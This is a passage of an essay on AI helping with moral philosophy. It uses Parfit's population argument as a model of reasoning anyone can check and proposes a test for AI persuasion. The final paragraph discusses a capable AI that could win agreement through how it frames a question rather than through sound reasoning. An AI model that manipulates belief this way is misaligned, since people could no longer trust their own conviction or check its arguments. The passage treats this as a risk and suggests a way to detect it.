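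A teenager can follow each step of Parfit's argument about which population is best, but philosophers had been writing about ethics for more than two thousand years before he published it. The argument doesn't settle the question, because people can accept its conclusion, as totalists do, or reject one of its steps, as critical-level theorists do. But it shows that several judgments that seem obvious can't all be true, and anyone can check this. An AI that found a hundred arguments as good as this one could greatly improve moral thinking, and people wouldn't need to trust it any more than they need to trust Parfit.

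MacAskill already finds AI useful in this way. Wiblin's summary of the interview mentions "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". AI could also resolve the factual disagreements behind some moral ones, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, and people could check that work by ordinary scientific methods. AI might then help settle questions that bias, missing facts or lack of time have left open, and the people who accepted the answers would also understand them.

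An argument that people can follow may still mislead them. Carlsmith points out that a highly capable AI might know that people's answer to a question would depend on how it presented the question. In that case, their being convinced by its argument is weak evidence that the conclusion is true. Researchers could test for this by asking the system to argue as well as it can for M with one group of people and against M with another. If both groups were convinced, neither should take its own conviction as evidence. If the arguments for M kept succeeding and the arguments against it kept failing, even after people had heard both sides and had plenty of time to look for mistakes, that would be real evidence for M.
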